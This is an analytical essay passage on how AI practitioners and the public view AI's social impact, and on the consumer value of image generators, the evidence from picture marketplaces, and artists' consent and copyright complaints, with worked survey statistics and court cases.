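*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found more pessimism in both groups. Loakman and Lin, language-technology researchers at the universities of Sheffield and Manchester, ran their survey in 2025. They recruited participants through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a website where people fill in one another's questionnaires. They also encouraged participants to pass the survey on.

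Loakman and Lin received replies from 336 people: 69 AI academics, 33 people from the AI industry and 234 members of the public. They removed practitioners who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5. Their analysis covers 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and most lived in Europe. Among the public, 30% worked in technology outside AI.

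Among public respondents, 83% thought AI's present impact on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. When asked about the long term (for example, in 10 years), 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners answered negatively, while 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners answered positively. The long-term question was slightly ambiguous because it asked how people expected AI's impact "to change", so someone who thinks AI does good now but will do less good later might have answered negatively.

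Loakman and Lin tested the differences with a Mann–Whitney test, which compares every practitioner with every member of the public. That makes $76 \times 212 = 16{,}112$ pairs. On AI's present impact, the practitioner gave the more favourable answer in 11,400 of them, with each tie counted as half. The probability that a randomly chosen practitioner is more favourable than a randomly chosen member of the public is therefore

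$$\frac{11{,}400}{16{,}112}\approx 0.71$$

A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. The practitioners were clearly more favourable, but many people in the public sample were less negative than many practitioners.

Respondents also picked the areas in which they thought AI had an overall positive impact. Among the public, 56% saw no net benefit in any area listed, compared with 21% of practitioners. The areas where the groups differed most included research, health care, education, entertainment and creativity. In these areas, practitioners were about two to four times as likely as the public to see a positive impact.

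No area won a majority in either group, so even among practitioners, fewer than half picked research as an area where AI does net good, and the public's share can't have been much above a quarter. These shares look much lower than the 57% of Americans who told Annenberg that AI would help medical research. Mentioning medicine makes "research" sound more useful, and a list produces lower figures than a direct question because people with no opinion about AI in research would probably leave it unpicked. Loakman and Lin discuss this area as the use of AI in academic work, where it speeds up experiments but also floods journals and reviewers with poor papers, which practitioners have to deal with themselves.

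The public was also more opposed than practitioners to letting companies train models on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Among the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Majorities of both groups also rejected the idea that AI can make art. The widest split was over whether AI can be creative, which 74% of the public strongly denied, compared with 32% of practitioners. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI can think and be conscious, but about a fifth of practitioners thought an AI system might one day need protections similar to human rights.

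### Why a sample of volunteers may be darker

People decide for themselves whether to answer a survey posted on Reddit, and those with strong feelings about AI have more reason to bother. Suppose a share $p$ of the population has a negative view, and people with that view are $k$ times as likely to answer as everyone else. The negative share among respondents is then

$$\frac{kp}{kp+(1-p)}$$

Annenberg's figure of 39% negative, from the summer of 2026, gives a rough value for $p$. To get from there to Loakman and Lin's 77%, $k$ would have to be about 5. That is high, but not absurd for a survey that spread through links and friends, since people who dislike AI often share online communities. Age explains little of the gap, because Annenberg's figure for adults aged 30 to 49 was 42%. Nationality probably doesn't explain it either, because Pew's international survey found Americans more worried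 about AI than people in most other countries. Some of the difference may come from the questions.

Volunteers can make a sample more negative or more positive about AI, depending on what draws them to take part. Enock and Margetts' British volunteers used chatbots heavily, so they were probably more favourable to AI than the general population.

Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for surveying members of a standing panel, which they say produces "a substantial response bias". Panel members may differ from people who refuse to join. But Pew recruits its panel at random, so its figures are a much better guide to how many people hold a view than those of Loakman and Lin, who acknowledge that their own sample mainly represents Europeans of one generation.

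The comparison between practitioners and the public is more trustworthy than either group's percentage. In the example above, self-selection multiplies the odds of a negative view, $p/(1-p)$, by $k$. If $k$ is the same for both groups, it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's. For long-term positive views, the practitioners' odds were about 4.4 times the public's in Loakman and Lin's survey and 6.2 times in Pew's, so both surveys show a large gap in the same direction. But self-selection may not have been equally strong in both groups, because an email from a university colleague may attract different people than a post on Reddit does.

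### Does the public undervalue AI research because it is uninformed?

A natural explanation for the gap is that practitioners know more. Loakman and Lin partly take this view: they call for a better-informed public, though they also want practitioners to engage more with people outside the industry. Writers on science communication call the general idea the deficit model, because it blames opposition to science on a lack of knowledge. Applied to AI research, the full argument needs four premises:

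1. The public rates AI research below its true worth.
2. The public knows much less about AI research than practitioners do.
3. Learning more about AI research would make people rate it higher.
4. Practitioners' higher rating is close to the truth.

The evidence that the public rates AI research poorly is weaker than it looks, because most of it concerns AI in general. When pollsters mention medical research, a majority of Americans respond favourably. A person who expects AI to eliminate jobs and spread false information could know all about AlphaFold and still call AI bad for society. No one has measured the value of AI research as a whole, so the claim that the public underrates it rests on an estimate.

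The public is aware of some of AI's faults, though it surely knows less than practitioners about how AI works. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 74.4% knew that an AI's answer can be wrong even when it sounds definite, and 67.6% rejected the idea that connecting AI to the internet stops it making things up. Pew found that the public and experts were about equally concerned about inaccurate information and bias. Where the public does seem to lack information, it is sometimes less pessimistic than experts. For example, 62% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

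The argument depends on whether knowledge raises approval, and the evidence is mixed. In its favour, Eom and colleagues found that support for federal funding of AI research rose from 35.2% among people with a high school education or less to 54.5% among those with a four-year college degree. The graduates were also somewhat more likely to call AI beneficial for society (27.8% against 20.8%). But they were about as likely as the least educated to call it mostly or very risky for society (48.1% against 48.3%), which suggests that education doesn't correct a mistaken fear of AI.

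Support for federal funding varies more with trust in science than with education. Eom and colleagues scored respondents on whether they regarded science as a reliable source of knowledge, accepted scientists' part in public decisions and thought science benefits society. Support was 32.0% among low scorers and 62.2% among high scorers. The comparison is a little circular, since people who think science benefits society will naturally want more of it. Still, a person can understand a research project and doubt that the researchers are acting in her interest.

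People who use AI more also tend to view it more favorably. YouGov found that 56% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive impact on society, compared with 19% of everyone else. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were more than twice as likely as non-users to expect AI to benefit medical research. But using a chatbot teaches people little about research, and people may use AI because they already like it.

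Age groups show the opposite pattern. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than those aged 65 and over (40% had heard "a great deal", against 11%), but they were more negative about AI's impact on the country and less hopeful about medical research. However, hearing about AI isn't the same as understanding it, and young people have more of their working lives at stake.

*As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), from the health research advocacy group Research!America, claims that Americans worry more about AI as they learn more about it, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. In polls for the group, the share who saw AI as a significant risk to their quality of life rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, while the share who saw tremendous potential to improve their lives fell from about 52% to 43%. But the polls did not measure knowledge, and AI itself changed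 enormously in those years, so people may have been reacting to new products and news of job losses. College graduates were more favourable than other people, but they also became more worried.

A fairer test would compare people who know different amounts but are otherwise alike. Loakman and Lin's sample comes a little closer to this. Members of the public who worked in technology outside AI presumably knew more about AI than the rest, but did not differ significantly from them. There were only about 64 of them, so the study could have missed a modest difference. An experiment would be better still. It could give a random half of a sample a balanced account of some AI research, including its drawbacks and failures, and measure whether their rating of it rises.

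Better information might lower the public's opinion of medical AI research, the kind of AI research it likes most. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health. Most were positive, few explained how the models generate text, and there was little coverage of the risks. Someone who knows medical AI mainly from such material could easily overrate it.

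### How far to trust practitioners

Practitioners are the best people to ask whether a method works, but knowing how to train a neural network gives them no special insight into what happens to wages, schools and elections, which also helps determine whether AI does society net good. Practitioners with similar expertise also disagree a great deal. In Pew's survey, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, including 63% of the men but only 36% of the women. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. A 27-point difference between men and women in the same field can hardly be due to ignorance.

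Practitioners also have a stake in AI's success, and three-quarters of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit them personally. Loakman and Lin suggest that self-interest could help explain why practitioners are more willing to use other people's data without consent, since faster research and successful products can lead to higher pay and promotion. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

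Having a stake in AI doesn't make a person's beliefs about it false, and some members of the public aren't neutral either, such as illustrators who fear for their income. But people who think AI does harm are less likely to go into the field, and some who come to think so leave. This would make practitioners more optimistic than the public even if their training had taught them nothing about AI's effects.

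Many who stay have serious doubts. Almost half of the 76 practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey thought AI's present impact was negative. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true share could be well below or above half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger survey, conducted in 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

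Researchers have not always explained what good their work is meant to do. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and noted what each paper presented as valuable about its own work. The most common values were technical, such as better performance, results that hold up on new data, and efficiency. Only 15% of the papers connected their work to a societal need, and 1% discussed potential harms.

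A paper that doesn't mention a social benefit may still lead to one. The authors were writing for specialists, who don't need to be told that a faster training method could be used in medicine. The papers are also old for the field, and in 2020 NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. But the study weakens the case against the public, because an outsider who read the field's most cited papers to find out what good they did would usually have found no answer.

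The motives of practitioners who think AI does net harm are less clear. Loakman and Lin suggest that they may stay in the field to steer it toward something better, but didn't ask them why they stay. A good salary or an interesting problem could also keep someone in the job.

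## What image generators are worth to the people who use them

Most people who use an image generator choose to, and many pay nothing, so they probably get some value from it. That value is harder to measure when the pictures are free, because there is no price to estimate it from. The best evidence comes from two markets for pictures and from a survey in which people were offered money to give up their AI tools.

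### Use value and consumer surplus

The use value of a picture is what it is worth to someone for her purpose, whether or not it is good art. Economists measure it by her willingness to pay, which is the most money she would give up to have the picture. Consumer surplus is that amount minus what she actually paid, added up across all users.

Suppose three people use a free image generator in the same month. Amir needs a picture for his café's menu and would otherwise have hired an illustrator for $60. Beth wants a picture of her daughter riding a dragon. She would pay up to $15, but an illustrator would charge $60, so she would have gone without. Carl makes 50 joke pictures for his friends, each worth about a cent to him.

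| User | Without the generator | Most they would pay for it | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Pays an illustrator $60 | $60.00 | $0 | $60.00 |
| Beth | Goes without | $15.00 | $0 | $15.00 |
| Carl | Goes without | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Total | | $75.50 | $0 | $75.50 |

The menu picture may earn Amir $100, but the generator is worth only $60 to him, because he could have got an equally good picture elsewhere for $60. Carl makes 50 of the 52 pictures but gets less than 1% of the surplus, so the number of pictures people make is a poor guide to what they gain. If the company began charging $20 a month for the generator, only Amir would keep using it, and the users' total surplus would fall to $40.

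### How many people use image generators, and for what

About a quarter of US adults use chatbots to make or edit images or videos. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that people made more than 200 million images with Google's Nano Banana in its first week and more than 50 billion by May 2026. Indians made over a billion images with ChatGPT within a month of OpenAI's April release, according to Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026).

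Use per person is more modest. OpenAI had over a billion active users by July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so the 4 billion pictures its tools produce each week average fewer than four per user, and many users make none. Multimedia was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT but still made up only 7.8% of messages in August, according to *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) gives October shares of 28.1% for practical advice, 21% for writing and 4.6% for coding.

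Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who all work at Google, also looked at what people wanted the pictures for. They sampled 2.1 million Nano Banana conversations from early 2026. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the requests or looked at the pictures. Software sorted the conversations into groups by topic and released only summaries and statistics, with random noise added. The researchers kept 375 groups that matched social media trends, 191 about branding and marketing, 135 about pictures of products for sale, 66 about buildings and rooms, and 64 about teaching and technical explanation.

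The social groups include pictures of users crying with celebrities in convenience stores, friends made bald, and users in football shirts. Other groups cover floor plans, business cards, and organic chemistry. These counts don't show how common each purpose is, because one group may contain 50 conversations and another many thousands. The researchers also left out personal pictures that didn't match a known trend, so one like Beth's might not appear.

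The conversations were short, with about 2.5 requests each. Even in Cambodia, which had the highest rate, users discarded a picture and retried with a similar request in only 21% of conversations. This may mean most people got roughly what they wanted, but some probably gave up.

### The argument that the public gains

People who defend image generators often argue that many people want pictures they can't make or afford, that generators supply them cheaply, and that the public therefore gains. The argument needs two more premises to reach its conclusion:

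1. Many people want pictures that they can't make or afford.
2. Image generators supply such pictures cheaply.
3. The pictures are worth more to the people who get them than they cost those people in money and time.
4. Other people don't lose as much as the users gain.

The usage figures show that people want pictures when they are free, but not that they would otherwise have gone without them. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not tell how much of the use was new or whether it replaced other tools. An older survey gives better evidence on this question. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 380 volunteers, mostly aged 13 to 26, for *Exploring the Impact of AI-generated Image Tools on Professional and Non-professional Users*. Of the 57 image-generator users who weren't artists, designers, filmmakers or art students, 54% said the tools let them carry out design ideas and 51% said they saved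 time and costs. The sample is small and self-selected, but these are the answers to expect from people who had ideas for pictures and lacked the skill to make them.

Generated pictures are far cheaper than commissioned ones. The leading companies charge developers between 1 and 21 cents a picture for their best models. On Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission artists, the average offer in two categories of picture was about 844 yuan ($120) in 2022 and early 2023. A commission, however, involves discussion and corrections that a generator may handle badly.

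Low production costs benefit users only if the seller passes on the savings. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a platform that charges buyers the most they are willing to pay for AI-generated content. In the model, buyers who switch to that content get no surplus, however cheap it is to make. Today's free tools avoid this problem, but their owners could start charging once users depend on them.

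### Generated pictures in a stock-image marketplace

Stock-image marketplaces license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest, which announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-generated pictures. Contributors had to label them, and buyers could see the labels.

The marketplace did not allow generated pictures of brands, for legal reasons. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. If $A$ is the average result for ordinary terms and $B$ is the average for brand names, the estimated effect is

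$$(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that changed the whole marketplace equally, such as a slump in advertising. It assumes the two kinds of search term would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they roughly had before the announcement.

The table gives the effects from the seventh month after the announcement onward, converted into ordinary percentages.

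| Monthly measure | All pictures | Pictures made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +119% | −20% |
| Active contributors | +89% | −22% |
| New pictures that sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new pictures that sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

The rise in total sales was closer to 48% than to the 39% that Goldberg and Lam report and Waikar (2025) repeats in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. Their estimate of 0.39 is an effect on the logarithm of sales (plus one, to allow for months with no sales), which corresponds to a rise of $e^{0.39}-1\approx 0.48$.

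Buyers paid a subscription for a set number of pictures, and generated ones cost the same as others. So a buyer who chose a generated picture presumably thought it suited her purpose better than the others she had seen, which is good evidence of use value. Sales also grew proportionally more for search terms with few pictures, where buyers were most likely to have gone without one.

The size of the gain is much less certain. Goldberg and Lam knew only whether each picture had ever sold, so they counted a picture licensed once the same as one licensed a hundred times. A subscriber with unused downloads could also take another picture at no extra cost, even if she had little use for it.

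Variety increased, but it isn't clear by how much. Goldberg and Lam converted each picture into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how much the distance from older pictures varied among each month's new ones. They put the rise at 28% to 35%, depending on the measure, but the estimate in their main results is 0.005 on an average of 0.081, or about 6%. They also estimated quality from how likely a similar picture was to sell before the change, and this rose by less than half a point from an average of about 49.

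Too many pictures can also leave buyers worse off by making good ones harder to find. In the model presented in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), if buyers are sensitive enough to the clutter, cheaper AI production reduces total welfare even though prices fall, because the buyers who care most about quality leave. Sales rose in the marketplace Goldberg and Lam studied, so clutter had not driven buyers away overall. But its staff reviewed every submission and rejected junk, which many websites don't do. Goldberg and Lam also suggest that the new arrivals made the best human-made pictures harder to find.

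Waikar quotes Goldberg as saying the findings "seem to be good news for consumers", which is reasonable. The paper says only that generated pictures are likely to benefit some consumers, and it doesn't add up everyone's gains and losses.

### The leak of an anime model

On 3 October 2022 NovelAI launched a generator for anime-style pictures. Three days later hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download it for free. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) treated the leak as a natural experiment, an accident that changes conditions for one group and not for another. They argue that generators had hardly affected Chinese picture markets before the leak, because people in China had little access to foreign services.

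Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders placed on Mihuashi from January 2022 to February 2023. They used the same method as Goldberg and Lam to compare orders for *tachie*, full-body drawings of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model couldn't make well. They report that the leak reduced the average price of tachie by 64% and raised the number of orders by 121% and revenue by 56%.

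Those three figures can't all be right. Revenue is the average price times the number of orders, and $0.36\times 2.21\approx 0.80$, which would be a fall of 20%. The figures are again effects on logarithms, this time large enough for the difference to matter a great deal. Converted properly, they mean that the price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%, which is consistent:

$$e^{-0.643}\times e^{1.21}=0.526\times 3.353\approx 1.76$$

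Most of the growth came from people who wanted pictures for personal use. The leak added about 130 personal orders a week, compared with 37 commercial ones. This fits the idea that many people had wanted a picture of a character but couldn't afford one. Only about a third of orders on the site were completed, but the number of completed orders also roughly tripled.

A rough calculation shows what this could be worth to customers. Set the old price and the old number of orders at 1. If customers' demand didn't change and the pictures were as good as before, everyone who already bought saves $1-0.526$ per picture, and new customers gain about half as much on average. The total gain is then about

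$$(1-0.526)\times\frac{1+3.353}{2}\approx 1.03$$

So customers would have gained slightly more than they previously spent on such pictures. But if the new orders were for simpler drawings, the price of a comparable picture fell by less than 47%, and the gain was smaller.

The study's evidence is also weaker than its precise figures suggest. It compares only two categories, so anything else that made anime characters more popular after October 2022 would look like an effect of the leak. The standard errors, which should show how far chance could have moved the results, are almost exactly zero because the method can't estimate them properly from two categories.

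The order records also do not show who used AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that artists used the model to work faster and charge less, but they did not observe this. People who downloaded the model and made their own pictures are not in the data, although they may have gained the most.

### Teachers, small businesses and disabled people

Teachers use generators for worksheets, diagrams and vocabulary pictures. Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that teachers and makers of educational material were relatively common among people requesting infographics and language aids. Students and individual researchers accounted for most of the identifiable requests for scientific illustrations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also mention veterinary teachers who generate pictures of airway defects in bulldogs, partly so that they can dissect fewer animal bodies.

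A generated diagram saves a teacher time only if it is accurate. A teacher can spot a misplaced bone, but a student using the diagram to learn anatomy may not. The records include what people asked for, but not whether the pictures were accurate or helped anyone learn more.

Small businesses used Nano Banana to make logos, menus and flyers, and to put products on plain white backgrounds. Gemini recognised relatively few of the brands in the marketing requests, which Tucker-Ray and colleagues take as a hint that some users were starting businesses. That is plausible, but the unrecognised brands also include fictional ones, which may come from class projects or games.

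A business can gain from better pictures without society gaining as much. If a café's new menu attracts customers from the café next door, some of its extra profit is money the other café loses. Once both cafés have attractive menus, neither may have more customers than before, although people may find it easier to choose a dish. The gain to society is clearest when a picture helps someone do something useful that they couldn't have done otherwise, such as selling handmade bags online without paying a photographer.

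Some disabled people may benefit more than anyone else. A person who can't control a pencil but can dictate a sentence can make a picture by herself instead of finding someone to draw it. Google's data don't describe individual users, so they can't show how often this happens. Consumer surplus may also understate her gain, because willingness to pay depends on income. If she is poor, she might offer only $5 for a picture that matters more to her than the $60 menu picture does to Amir.

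### What users would accept to give up AI

The closest thing to a direct estimate of users' gains covers all generative AI tools together. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each user whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500.

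This measures willingness to accept, the least money a person would take to give up something she already has. It is usually higher than what she would pay to get the same thing. If $F(p)$ is the share of users who would accept an offer of $p$ dollars, the average is the area under the curve of those who would refuse:

$$\int_0^{500}\bigl(1-F(p)\bigr)\,dp$$

Half of users would give up every such tool for about $11 a month or less (the median), but a minority would want hundreds of dollars, and the average was $124.50. Multiplying that average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

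It is unclear how much of this comes from pictures. About 36% of the users in March made images, videos or other media with AI. Other things being equal, they were 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept the money than users who didn't, but the margin of error was about 4 points, so there may be no difference. People who used AI to look for information were 7.4 points less likely to accept. Making pictures seems to add little to the value of AI tools for the typical user, though a few people like Amir may value it more.

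If pictures' share of the value matched multimedia's share of ChatGPT messages (7.8%), pictures would be worth about $14 billion a year to Americans. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because a message about a picture need not be worth as much as one about a medical symptom. The survey also asked volunteers from Prolific a hypothetical question, and people may refuse imaginary money more readily than real money.

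### Trivial pictures, uninformed buyers and losses to others

Consumer surplus counts what a picture is worth to its user, so even a joke that amuses a friend adds something. Many of the pictures in Google's data do look trivial, and critics may object that people use a free tool for things of little worth. That objection is stronger against people who cite billions of pictures as proof of a large benefit. Trivial pictures can even be a net loss. If each picture costs the company 4 cents to make, Carl's 50 jokes cost $2 and are worth 50 cents to him, but he has no reason to stop because he doesn't pay the $2.

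Another objection is that a purchase shows a benefit only if the buyer knows what she is getting. A customer might pay $30 for a portrait that she thinks an artist drew by hand and values at $50. If she would value it at only $20 knowing that AI made it, she has lost $10, although the sale looks like a gain of $20. Such mistakes could matter, since people tend to rate a picture lower when they learn that AI made it. They probably don't explain Goldberg and Lam's results, because that marketplace showed buyers the labels and suspended contributors who lied. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether customers on Mihuashi knew how artists had made the pictures.

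The objection that a market total leaves out losses to other people is the most serious. Higher sales and revenue can't settle whether the public gains, and neither can consumer surplus, because none of them subtracts those losses. In the example, Amir saves the $60 that his illustrator used to earn. She also gets back the time she would have spent on the picture. If she would have done the job for as little as $45, her loss is $15. Subtracting that and the company's cost of $2.08 for 52 pictures from the users' surplus leaves

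$$75.50-15.00-2.08=58.42$$

There is still a gain here, mostly because Amir's picture now takes almost no labour and Beth has one she would have gone without. Whether there is still a gain in the real world also depends on external costs, such as those to people whose faces appear in fake pictures. In the example, the public would be worse off if these external costs exceeded $58.42.

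## Whether image generators take from artists

When a café owner generates a picture for his menu, the illustrator he would have hired loses a commission. If the developers trained the generator on her pictures without asking her, she may have a second complaint. People often treat the two complaints as a single charge of theft, but an artist can have just one of them, and a remedy for one may not address the other.

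### Two imaginary generators

Suppose a company trains a generator only on pictures it has licensed, and every contributor read and signed the contract and received a fair price. Amir's illustrator did not sign one, and the company did not use her work. She still loses the $60 job, because the generator makes a good menu picture.

Suppose another company copies every picture on the illustrator's website without asking. People use its generator only for pictures they would never have paid an artist to make, such as Beth's daughter riding a dragon. No artist loses work, but if it is wrong to use someone's pictures without permission, the company has still wronged her.

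In practice, the complaint that developers used pictures without permission is connected to the complaint that generators compete with artists. Developers got far more pictures by not asking than they could have licensed in the same time, which probably gave them better generators sooner. But a right to refuse would give a single artist little power over the competition she faces. If 500 of Stable Diffusion's 160 million training pictures were hers, they would make up about 3 in every million, and the company could drop them all without any customer noticing.

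### The argument from consent

The complaint about permission has three premises:

1. Developers copied artists' pictures and used them to build a product without asking.
2. Artists are entitled to decide whether a company may use their pictures in this way.
3. No benefit to other people was large enough to justify going ahead without permission.

If all three are true, developers wronged these artists, including those who have never lost a commission.

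Hardly anyone disputes the first premise for the early generators, since LAION gathered its pictures from the open web. Some artists found out what was happening through DeviantArt, one of the largest art-sharing sites, where they were already members. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) describes how the site launched a generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022 and entered every member's pictures into the training data by default. After protests, DeviantArt reversed the default two days later.

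The argument depends mainly on the second premise. One reason to accept it is that artists put pictures online so that people would see them and perhaps hire them, which isn't the same as agreeing to help build a competitor. Most people seem to accept this, including 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that 70.5% of creative professionals in the US and 74.9% in the UK opposed training on artists' work without consent. Adobe has an interest in this result, because it advertises its own generator, Firefly, as trained on licensed pictures. The practitioners' answers are harder to dismiss, because many practitioners would benefit from free training data.

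The usual reply in online arguments compares a model to an art student. A student looks at thousands of pictures without asking permission, learns from them, and may later sell work in a similar style. Copyright protects particular pictures but not styles, and few artists would want that to change, since they learned the same way. The face experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues gives the reply some support, since a model trained on enough pictures mostly learns what they have in common.

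Artists answer that a company training a model is different from a student learning to draw. The company has to make digital copies of the pictures to train the model, and the model occasionally reproduces one of them almost exactly. A student also takes years to learn and may then finish a few pictures a week, while users of image generators make billions of pictures. Artists could accept everyone learning from their work because each learner added so little competition.

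The point about scale is strong, but it supports the other complaint, because scale matters mainly because it leaves artists with less work. If the wrong is using pictures without permission, a generator with ten users would be just as wrong. The point about copying fits the consent argument better. But search engines also copy pictures to make thumbnails without asking, and few artists object because the thumbnails bring them visitors. Perhaps, then, a company needs permission when it copies an artist's work to make a substitute for it. The comparison with students doesn't refute this version, because nobody copies a whole industry's output to teach one student. On this version, though, the second imaginary company did much less wrong, since its generator replaced nobody.

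Someone who judges actions by their consequences could reject the third premise if the gains to users were large and there was no other way to get them. Adobe showed another way when it trained Firefly mainly on pictures from its own stock library and released a test version in March 2023, seven months after Stable Diffusion. That suggests the public might not have had to wait long for a licensed generator, though Adobe already owned one of the world's largest picture libraries and could build on published research. Whether artists consented to Firefly's training is also open to question. Many contributors had accepted the library's terms before Adobe had a generator, and about 5% of the training pictures were themselves AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney.

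### What courts have decided

In the United States, the main legal question is whether training a generator counts as fair use, an exception that lets people use copyrighted work without permission. Goldberg and Lam list the four factors that judges must weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it is used, and the effect on the market for the original. The fourth factor makes artists' loss of work relevant to whether training was legal. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office argued that large amounts of generated work in the same style could harm a market even if no picture is a copy, but judges don't have to follow its view. The question was still open at the end of 2026.

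In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California, in a case called Andersen v. Stability AI. They allege that the companies used their pictures without permission and that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of them. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims that October, but in August 2024 he let an amended version of the copyright claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. He therefore found that the artists had an arguable case, but did not find that anyone had infringed their copyright.

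Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the UK High Court over both the training of Stable Diffusion and the pictures it produced. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training, because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK, and its claim about the model's output. The remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that it was not, because the model doesn't store or reproduce the pictures it was trained on. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, about generated pictures that bore its watermarks, and received permission to appeal on the copyright point. The court did not decide whether someone may train a generator in the UK without permission.

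German courts have considered an earlier step, building the collection. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while compiling its index. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024, relying on an exception for scientific research, and a higher court rejected his appeal in December 2025. The ruling makes it harder to treat research and products differently, because a non-profit group can lawfully copy pictures for research and publish the index, and a company can then use that index to build something it sells.

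The Hollywood studios' lawsuits against Midjourney are mainly about the images it produces. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar case in September. The studios allege that Midjourney trained on their films and that users can easily obtain pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. Midjourney has argued that its training was fair use. Even a complete victory for the studios might do little for most illustrators, because copyright can protect a famous character, but an illustrator hired for the way she draws trees has no such character to protect.

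### Artists who post less

Crowding out is the fall in human-made work when generated work enters the same market. Economists have looked for it on websites where artists publish. But artists may post less either because viewers have turned to generated pictures or because the artists don't want their work used for training. Only the first reason involves lost demand, and the second seems to be the main one on DeviantArt.

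Lin followed artists whose work had appeared in DeviantArt's daily featured section before 2021, leaving out those who used AI. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, whose pictures a generator can imitate, with 559 artists who make things such as jewellery and dolls by hand. After DreamUp's launch, the digital artists posted 21% less than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. The average had been about 1.4 posts a month, so this is one fewer picture every three or four months. The estimate is not very stable, since a different statistical method put the fall at 12%, with a margin of error that included zero.

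Of these artists, 1,467 also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists in this group posted 24% less on DeviantArt but only 6% less on Instagram, and the Instagram drop could be due to chance. Lin concludes that artists were producing as much as before but withholding some of it from DeviantArt, and finds no evidence that generated pictures had drawn viewers away from them. Withholding is a plausible explanation because Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been public for months by then, and most artists on DeviantArt complained only once they learned that their own pictures were in the training data. But the Instagram result is compatible with anything from an 18% fall to an 8% rise, so artists may also have been producing somewhat less.

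Other cases that Lin describes also suggest that distrust matters. When the Chinese site LOFTER introduced a generator in March 2023, artists posted 40% to 50% less, and they did not return to their old rate after the site removed it. If competition were the only reason for the drop, posting should have partly recovered, although artists could still have been competing with generators elsewhere. On another website, photographers cut their uploads by about 40% after the site released their pictures in a collection for AI research.

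### Competition on Pixiv

Better evidence of lost demand comes from Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime-style drawings and comics with over 100 million registered users. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) analyses 10.5 million posts by artists who were already active there when NovelAI launched its image generator in October 2022. It compares illustrators with comic artists from April 2021 to March 2023. Generators at the time were bad at keeping a comic's characters looking the same in every panel. In November 2022, AI produced about 22% of the site's new illustrations but only 4% of its new comics.

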